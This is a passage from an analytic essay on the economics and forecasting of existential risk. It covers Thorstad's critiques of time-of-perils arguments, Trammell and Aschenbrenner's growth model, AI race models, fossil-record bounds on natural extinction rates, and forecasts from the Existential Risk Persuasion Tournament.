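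If two dangerous centuries each carry a 20% risk and every later century carries a 0.1% risk, the safe future is worth 999*v*. A 10% cut in the first century's risk then adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.04*v*, from the dangerous period and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 15.98*v*, from the safe period, for a total of about 16*v*. Thorstad tabulates other cases with the same 10% cut and 20% present risk.

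| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad's working paper and the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* both mistakenly give 160 centuries in the text for a later risk of 0.1%. The formula and tables in both documents give 16 centuries, and 160 is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%.

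A one-off risk reduction has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving it and good reason to spend heavily on safety. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die even if they reduce today's risk, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

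In this model, nearly all the value of a one-off cut in risk depends on a lasting reduction that someone else makes or that happens on its own. If risk falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, the whole future is worth about 641*v*, compared with 4*v* if it never falls. Raising the chance of that fall by one percentage point is therefore worth about 6.4*v*. Shortening the dangerous period from five centuries to two is worth about 311*v*, since the future is worth only 330*v* when the danger lasts five. The model doesn't account for how hard any of these changes would be to achieve, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth may be much easier than ending the danger earlier.

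Thorstad doubts that the fall in existential risk will happen. He finds the arguments from economic growth, greater wisdom and space settlement inconclusive, and sets aside the argument from AI as too large to address in a paper.

### Cumulative and per-century risk

A calculation can also obscure the difference between one-off and lasting reductions. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023, published in *Ethics* in 2024), Thorstad argues that several writers value a change in cumulative risk over the whole future, even though people today can mostly change only the risk in nearby centuries.

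His main example comes from Bostrom, who imagines Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad grants that this is not strictly false, but he calls it misleading. The multiplication works only if the one in 100 million is an added chance of surviving all ten million centuries. At a constant rate, even that chance requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (he gives 1.6). Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly minute improvement would therefore require cutting the risk about a hundred thousandfold and keeping it that low for a billion years.

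If the cut applies to this century alone, the Ord-Adamczewski model gives far fewer lives saved than Bostrom's 100 million. Each century in Bostrom's scenario holds a billion lives. If the risk is 20% a century, averting a catastrophe now saves about five billion lives on average, so cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million saves 50. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the same cut saves 10,000. Bostrom's figure follows only if surviving this century nearly guarantees surviving the rest of the billion years. He implicitly assumes lasting safety, which may be right but needs its own defence.

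Thorstad finds a related problem in a study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, which on their most favourable estimates costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad objects that they ignore all the other risks that might kill the people saved. With a total risk of 20% a century, he puts the cost per year of life at $50 to $200 if the 1% cut is permanent, and at $250 to $1,000 if it lasts one century. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. On these figures, a permanent cut is only five times as cost-effective as a one-century cut, because humanity can expect to last only about five centuries.

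Thorstad also treats keeping cumulative risk low as a coordination problem between generations. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. Each would have to restrain itself mostly for the benefit of people not yet born, and no generation can punish its successors for abandoning that restraint. A lasting reduction that depends on continued effort has to overcome this problem in every generation.

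### How much credence lasting safety deserves

Thorstad's critics mostly dispute how confidently he applies his algebra, not the algebra itself. *Extinction risk and longtermism* would give 5% or 10% credence to something securing humanity's long-term survival, and treats this as enough to make a one-off risk reduction very valuable. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of nearly zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would reach that state before another struck. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow, which is still an enormous amount to someone who thinks the future could hold 10⁵² lives.

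Under the time-of-perils formula, the expected value of reducing risk today depends heavily on the credence that risk will later fall to a very low level. If the risk fell after two centuries to one in a million per century, a 10% cut today would be worth about 16,000*v*. A 1% credence in that outcome adds 160*v* to the cut's expected value, far more than the 0.1*v* the cut is worth under a constant risk. A credence of one in 100,000 adds only 0.16*v*, so the expected value stays small.

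Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that naming the possibility does not justify assigning it a 1% probability. The hypothesis combines several claims: that risk is now 10% or 20% a century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. There are countless equally specific stories about the far future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. He compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A standard reply is that one can invent other gods who punish belief. He adds that each further appeal to a small probability shrinks the expected value again.

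The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied in the comments that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell argued that being confident no technology of the coming centuries could make humanity safe is itself a strong claim.

Both have a point. It is hard to defend certainty that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, or that it has any other fixed floor. But giving up that certainty does not by itself justify a 1% credence in lasting safety. That credence has to cover every part of the scenario, including a billion years without a relapse, and shorter or less complete safety would be worth much less. Evidence about whether large reductions in risk have ever lasted, and for how long, would do more to settle the number than further argument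 about who has to justify their starting point.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* also replies that the rate might be constant but far lower than Thorstad's pessimists suppose. Yew-Kwang Ng's view of Stern's figure would put it at 0.01% a year or less, which is about 1% a century. Thorstad agrees that lower risk strengthens the case for reducing it. At 1% a century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 11*v*, about twenty times its value at 20%. A lower total risk also makes work on a single danger more valuable. Removing a threat that adds half a percentage point to this century's risk is worth 0.025*v* when the total is 20%, and 0.5*v* when the total is 1%. But a one-off 10% cut in the total risk is worth 0.1*v* at either rate, so uncertainty about which constant rate is correct does not change its value.

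## Economic models of risk in a growing economy

Some economists think that growing wealth could lower the annual rate of existential risk. People in a rich society gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose in an existential catastrophe, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk could then fall even if nobody cared much about the distant future.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two early economic models of risk, by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). In both models, inventors choose between technology that raises consumption and technology that makes people safer. As society gets richer, it shifts towards safety and accepts slower growth. In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but faster growth can lower the total risk because society sooner becomes rich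 enough to spend heavily on safety.

In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) compared the resulting path of risk to a Kuznets curve, an upside-down U. Economists use the term for pollution that rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean it up. Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell, and their version is the most developed argument that growth will end the time of perils.

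### Technology without policy

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world that has no safety policy. Each level of technology carries its own annual hazard, and society passes through the levels in a fixed order. The summed hazard from a stretch of levels is its annual hazard multiplied by the time spent there. A stretch with a hazard of 0.2% a year adds 10% if society takes fifty years to pass through it, but 5% if it takes twenty-five.

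Faster progress can therefore look more dangerous than it is. People living through an acceleration would see the hazard rise sooner, but with slower progress they would have faced the same dangers later and for longer.

If technology stagnated at a level that carried a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe, the risk would stay there and catastrophe would eventually be certain, as it is under any constant rate above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

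This result depends on the assumption that technology alone determines the hazard. In another of their examples, safety policies and tools improve over time regardless of other technology, and the hazard equals the technology level divided by the square of the time elapsed. A world that froze its technology would then have some chance of surviving forever, while one that accelerated enough would have none. People who expect treaties and institutions to keep improving regardless of technological progress therefore have less reason to fear stagnation.

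The simple model also gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. If technology has raised the hazard so far, speeding up its development relies on what the authors call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### A planner who can buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner next add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The technology level, *A*, is the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. The planner chooses the share of it, *x*, that people actually consume. They give up the rest through bans on dangerous production or spending on services such as pandemic detection. The annual hazard is

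*h* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

- The constant *k* sets the overall scale of the danger.
- α (alpha) measures how quickly technology adds danger. If policy stays the same, a 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by about α%.
- β (beta) measures how well sacrifice works. Cutting *x* by 1% lowers the hazard by about β%. The authors assume that β is greater than 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most.

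They also assume that β is greater than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles while people keep consuming the same amount. The advance doubles the hazard, but *x* halves, which divides the hazard by four, so the hazard falls by half overall. If α were 2.5, with β still 2, keeping consumption constant would raise the hazard by about 40%. When β is no greater than α, only a fall in consumption towards zero can prevent catastrophe, and they count that as another way of destroying civilisation.

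A further parameter, γ (gamma), describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption reduces that value to about 35% of what it was. When γ is above 1, the wellbeing that consumption can provide has an upper limit.

At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the future is not yet worth much. The hazard rises at α times the growth rate of technology. Later, sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and the planner weighs the cost of cutting consumption by another 1% against the benefit:

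1. If people consume *C*, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−γ), so the cut costs 1% of *C* × *C*^(−γ), or 1% of *C*^(1 − γ).
2. The cut lowers the hazard by β%. If the future of civilisation is worth *V*, this gains β% of *h* × *V*.
3. The planner keeps cutting until the two are equal, which happens when *h* = *C*^(1 − γ)/(β*V*).

In this equation, the long-run path of the hazard depends on γ. If γ is above 1, *V* approaches a ceiling while consumption keeps growing, so the hazard falls exponentially. At a γ of 1.5, each fourfold increase in consumption eventually halves the hazard. If γ is 1, the numerator stays at 1 while *V* grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls like 1/*t*, which is so slow that the total hazard over all time is infinite. If γ is below 1, *V* grows as fast as the numerator and the hazard settles at a constant. Humanity therefore has some chance of lasting forever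 only if γ is above 1.

The table uses the values from the authors' simulation for everything except γ.

| γ | Annual hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% | zero |
| 1 | falls like 1/*t* | zero |
| 1.1 | falls by about 0.1% of itself each year | above zero |
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% of itself each year | about 65% from today |
| 2 | falls by about 0.7% of itself each year | above zero |

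Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1, and describe estimates of up to 2 as standard. That evidence comes from people at ordinary levels of wealth, but the survival result depends on γ staying above 1 at levels of consumption nobody has experienced.

### What the simulation implies

The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so its 75th year is about the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, with α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5. The values of *k*, α and β were chosen partly to make today's hazard about 0.1% a year, matching Stern's figure, so the simulation is not evidence for that figure.

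The hazard rises from 0.1% a year today to a peak of roughly 0.18% in about 25 years, then starts to fall. The chance of avoiding a human-caused catastrophe forever, from today onward, is about 65%. This corresponds to a hazard of 0.43 summed over all future years, about nine-tenths of which comes after the peak. At the long-run decline of 0.4% a year, the hazard takes nearly 600 years to fall by 90%. This is much slower than the drop within a few centuries that would make a one-off risk reduction today most valuable.

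The sacrifices are also very large. Potential consumption keeps growing by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% in the long run. Two centuries after the peak, the planner gives up more than nine-tenths of what people could consume, although they still consume over seven times as much as today.

The hazard in this model stays low only while the sacrifices continue. If a government dropped every safety measure two centuries after the peak, the hazard would jump from about 0.07% to nearly 10% a year. If voters never let the government give up more than half of potential consumption, the hazard would start rising again within about sixty years of the peak, and catastrophe would be certain.

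Technology must also keep advancing quickly. With these values, even the best policy gives no chance of surviving forever unless technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth easily meets that condition. A single burst of progress makes much less difference than sustained growth. In the model, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

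Faster growth can shorten humanity's expected future if γ is below 1. A world that stopped at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology would eventually suffer a catastrophe, but it might last a very long time first. A growing world would soon reach a higher constant rate of risk.

### When the danger comes from new inventions

In the models discussed so far, the danger comes from having a technology, which makes it a state risk. If the danger comes from developing the technology, it is a transition risk, and stopping development becomes the safest choice.

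In Jones's 2016 model, developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. Each new technology carries the same risk no matter when it is developed, so the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk. Only leaving some technologies undeveloped would reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when γ is above 1, the best plan in this model is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop permanently.

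They extend their own formula to cover such dangers by multiplying the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Without policy, everything depends on whether ζ is above or below 1:

- If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual hazard and halves the time, so the total stays the same.
- If ζ is below 1, the annual hazard less than doubles, and faster progress lowers the total.
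- If ζ is above 1, perhaps because hurried work is careless, faster progress raises the total.

A planner who responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures can raise this threshold. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 5 and the planner has already begun making sacrifices. But this depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do that, while protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory. The paper stresses that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

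The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. The December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) focuses instead on the growth rate that minimises total risk, and finds that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces risk.

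Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world must make 100 advances to reach safety. Each year until then, it faces a state risk of 0.1% plus a transition risk of 0.1% times the square of the number of advances made that year.

| Advances a year | Years needed | Summed state risk | Summed transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 25% |

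The safest speed here is one advance a year. If the state risk were a quarter as high, the safest speed would be one advance every two years.

The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper on this best rate: "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." 2PM goes too far in treating this as a general case against slowing down, because the same passage explains that the best rate can be finite, and a world already growing faster than that would become safer by slowing down. The 2024 text also explicitly says it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In the model, faster growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

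### Thorstad's objections

According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but does not find it convincing. His objections are to Aschenbrenner's earlier model.

In that model, consumption drives the risk. Thorstad replies that the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technological growth. A society could consume very little and still know how to make a lethal virus. The later model largely meets this objection, because the hazard rises directly with technology and, in the extended version, with the pace of invention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the later model is robust to his criticism.

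The later model does not resolve his doubt about whether more safety work would be enough, because it assumes the answer by making β greater than α. The paper uses estimates of what risk reduction costs to defend its assumption that sacrifice has diminishing returns, but those estimates don't show that safety measures can outpace the dangers of new technology. Nobody has measured either parameter for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

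Safety technology can also be dangerous. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might be able to push one towards it, and vaccine research can involve handling or creating dangerous viruses. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that every further sacrifice lowers the hazard.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real societies may not behave optimally. Protection from extinction is a public good, so a country that restrains itself bears the whole burden while everyone else shares the benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to do too little. The planner in the later model does not have to be especially generous to future generations. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit 200 years away counts for less than 2% of the same benefit today. But the model has a single planner, so it leaves out the problem of getting many governments to cooperate.

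Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their conclusion, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments' policies are far from optimal even at ordinary discount rates. The effect depends on the kind of failure. With the simulation's values, starting the best policy fifty years late would lower civilization's chance of lasting forever from 65% to about 60%, and starting it a century late would lower the chance to about 42%. If the hazard were always four times as high as under the best policy, the chance would be about 18%. All of these failures leave some chance of survival, whereas a permanent limit on sacrifice makes catastrophe certain.

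The model is also hard to test against present spending. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also target smaller disasters. But the planner in their simulation would spend nothing for another 25 years. They call this potentially unappealing, and note that a small change to the formula would start the spending earlier without affecting the long run.

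### Paying to reduce the risk from AI

Jones reaches a very different answer about present spending in his work on AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI might speed up growth but also cause extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks how much safety is worth buying.

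He starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, if the spending reduces the risk effectively enough. In most cases of his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The case for spending now therefore does not depend on any claim about permanent safety.

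*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares futures in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. In the best case, AI shares humanity's goals and the economy grows at roughly the historical growth rate of computing, 20–30% a year. In others, AI with different goals causes human extinction, at once or later. A benevolent planner would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction. If the risk cannot be cut to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI.

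That preference can reverse if wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, because the possible gain might then justify the gamble. The planner would still give up a lot for safety. A ceiling on wellbeing supports caution here for much the same reason that it produces falling risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which is that extra wealth eventually adds little while survival remains valuable.

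Growiec and Prettner also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, with people no longer able to interfere in what AI does. The Kuznets curve, however, assumes that people can keep tightening policy as society gets richer. If they lose control while risk is still rising, they can't use later wealth to make themselves safe again.

### Races between developers

A company racing its rivals considers only its own share of the harm from a catastrophe, whereas a planner would consider all of it. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both the total effort put into speed and the chance that AGI, once built, causes catastrophe. When the market is large enough, firms keep racing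 even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

Companies might instead slow down together, as the heads of several American AI firms proposed in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety. If the hazard is high, the firms can sustain a slower pace, and racing is not an equilibrium because each firm does better by slowing down whatever the other does. If the hazard is intermediate, both racing and slowing down are equilibria,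 so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety favours slowing down, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

Firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others stop. If they can't observe one another properly, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will stop first.

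*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, models three labs racing through the dangerous takeoff period, when AI capabilities rise rapidly. The labs get through it in 18 months, but a common rule on how much of their computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months. They hurry because there is a prize for leading and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Averaging over the order in which these two causes are removed, Gan attributes 65% of the extra catastrophe risk to the prize if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

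In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. But if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated.

Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single regulated lab that can move computing power from customers to safety research. The best plan that limits how much service customers lose cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case. Under this plan, safety research gets the most computing power relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early lowers risk from then on. In the growth models, by contrast, society spends more on safety later, when it is richer.

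These gains depend on the danger ending when the takeoff does. In the 75% case, a simpler plan with a fixed safety share lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 58%. If a quarter of the final state hazard persists afterwards, shrinking only as safety knowledge grows, the same plan leaves the probability at about 85%. If all of it persists, the probability is over 99%.

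## Estimates of the annual rate from the natural record and from forecasters

The growth models mostly assume a value for today's annual risk, often Stern's unmeasured figure of 0.1%. Fossil evidence of how long humans and other species have lasted limits how high the actual annual risk from natural causes can be. Human-made dangers are too recent to have left such a record, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate their risk.

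### How dangerous nature can be

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humanity has survived to put an upper bound on the combined annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk had been high, humans would probably have died out long ago. This method doesn't require any past human extinctions to count, and it covers natural hazards that scientists have yet to discover, which adding up known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would leave out.

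Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At Stern's constant 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in 10⁸⁷. At 1 in 14,000 a year it would be about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be 10%. The paper concludes with near certainty that the annual rate is below 1 in 14,000, and with modest confidence that it is below 1 in 87,000. Both bounds are lower if the count starts from an earlier date.

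| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate giving a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long | Annual rate giving a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

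The true rate could be far below any of these. It isn't necessarily 90% likely to be below a figure in the last column, because that probability depends on how plausible each rate was to begin with.

If the rate varied, the calculation still limits its average. It assumes that natural dangers are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. The tightest bound also assumes that the whole genus can be treated as one survivor, even though *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out. The lifespans of hominin species offer a partial check. Their median is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If each species faced a constant extinction rate, those medians correspond to about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year, so the rate for single species seems to have been about as low as the tightest bound requires.

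Other records mostly agree with these bounds. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above the tightest bound but below the others. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions fit less well, since one estimate puts those above 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. But human communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no population crash around that time.

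The natural record is the best evidence that a low rate can last, and the rate stayed low without any human effort. But even a constant rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would be too high for a very long future, since the cumulative risk over a million years would be 68%.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can work out how long it has survived. If science always took 200,000 years to appear, every species that dated its own fossils would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its past had been, so a long record might reflect luck rather than low risk.

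Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how a species acquires the ability to study its own past. The ability might come from a single chance event that is equally likely at any time, from one that becomes likelier as the population grows, from several chance events in sequence, or after a fixed time. For each model, they recalculate which extinction rates fit a 200,000-year record, given that someone is there to observe it.

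In the first model the bias is small, however slowly observers tend to appear. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, while science takes a million years on average. The few species that develop science before they die out will do so within about 1,000 years, so their record of survival will be short. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low rate. Even in the worst case, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

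The bound weakens much more under the fixed-time model, because the years required for observers to appear provide no evidence about the danger. If observers could not have appeared in the first 100,000 years, only the remaining 100,000 count, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 becomes 1 in 43,000. If they needed 190,000 years, it becomes about 1 in 4,300. The bound can weaken almost as much under the second and third models, but only if observers are extraordinarily unlikely to appear early. For a rate of 1 in 14,000 to look typical, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years would have to be less than one in a trillion.

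Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that degree of confidence unreasonable. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence that the timing of cultural change can vary by more than 100,000 years, though people can make art long before they can date fossils. The comparison with other mammals is a stronger reply to the objection, since human observers could have appeared whether or not those species survived.

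### Whether species become safer with age

A record of survival is a guide to the future only if the extinction rate stays roughly the same as a species gets older. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that it does among related species, though different groups have different rates. Under Van Valen's law, a species that has lasted ten million years is as likely to die out in the next million as a related species that has just appeared.

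*Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes an exception among foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures whose shells fossilise well. A species' chance of extinction rises from about 8% per million years at an age of one million years to 17% at 40 million. Variation between species can't explain this rise, because a mixture of species with different constant rates produces a falling average. Some data on marine plankton show signs of a slight fall, which could come from either such a mixture or species becoming safer as they age.

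Sandberg concludes that natural survival is roughly exponential, meaning the extinction rate is roughly constant, though the data have many problems. A doubling of the rate over 40 million years would hardly affect a species as young as ours. But the record gives no reason to expect that humanity will become safer by lasting longer.

Changed conditions are a bigger concern than age. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bounds still help in judging claims about how large these risks are now. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern life has multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

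### Ord's estimate for the century

Purely human-made dangers have no long record. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 to AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war, and about 1 in 10,000 to natural events such as asteroid impacts and eruptions. The natural figure is close to the tightest fossil bound of 0.0115% per century. The other figures are Ord's own judgement.

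A 1 in 6 risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.18% a year, which is 26 times the loosest upper bound on the natural rate and nearly 1,600 times the tightest. The even spread is artificial, because the largest part of the risk comes from AI and could be mostly concentrated in the transition to advanced AI. If the AI danger passed within the century and everything else continued unchanged, the later rate would be about 0.08% a year, still far above the natural rate.

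Growiec and Prettner cite Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 as a probability of human extinction by 2100, but his estimate runs to about 2120 and includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most systematic attempt to collect such judgements ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants first made predictions alone, then experts discussed theirs with other experts and superforecasters with other superforecasters. The organisers then merged expert and superforecaster teams for a second debate, and finally showed each group what other groups had written.

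The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant dates they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and paid them for the accuracy of those predictions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, says there is limited evidence that this method rewards good long-range forecasting.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 9%.

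The experts and superforecasters were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds. Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook on danger as well as knowledge of each subject.

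### What the forecasts imply for each year

Tournament participants gave probabilities for several dates, so their answers can show whether they expected the annual rate to rise or fall. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 and 0.3% by 2050. The difference is 0.29% over twenty years, or about 0.015% a year. The table applies the same method to the medians Hadshar reports, taking the first period as eight years.

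| Forecast of extinction | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause (superforecasters) | 0.0013% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI (AI experts) | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Natural events other than disease (superforecasters) | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

The superforecasters expected the total rate to rise more than tenfold after 2030 and then level off. Their rate for AI was still rising in the second half of the century, while the AI experts expected the AI rate to peak earlier and then fall by about a quarter. The forecast rate for natural risks is roughly 1 in 2 million a year, well below the fossil bounds. It is also almost flat, which gives some reassurance that the participants were not just giving larger numbers for later dates.

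Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applies the same approach to pandemics. He looks for a narrower "time of perils", a jump in biological risk once many people can engineer viruses, and finds one in the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters. The experts gave a 1.22% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. Those figures imply an annual rate of about 0.15% until 2030, 0.36% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' rate doubles to 0.06% and then falls to 0.05%. The experts' peak rate is almost six times the superforecasters', but the two groups' rates after 2050 are nearly the same.

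For later centuries, forecasters in the tournament estimated when humans would go extinct. Bridget Williams reports that the superforecasters' median answer was the year 15,000, with a 95% chance of extinction by about the year 1.6 million. The experts' median was the year 6261, with a 95% chance by about the year 4.75 million. These dates and the forecasts for 2100 give the following average rates.

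| Group | Up to 2100 | From 2100 to the median year | From the median year to the 95% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.005% | 0.00014% |
| Experts | 0.079% | 0.015% | 0.00005% |

Both groups' answers therefore imply that the rate eventually falls to something like the natural level, but slowly. The superforecasters also gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2250, which implies a rate of about 0.027% a year between 2100 and 2250, twice the rate for the late twenty-first century. In Thorstad's calculations, a one-off cut in risk has great value only if the danger passes within a few centuries and the later rate is very low. The forecasts don't meet these conditions, since the experts' average rate after 2100 is still about 1.5% a century for four thousand years.

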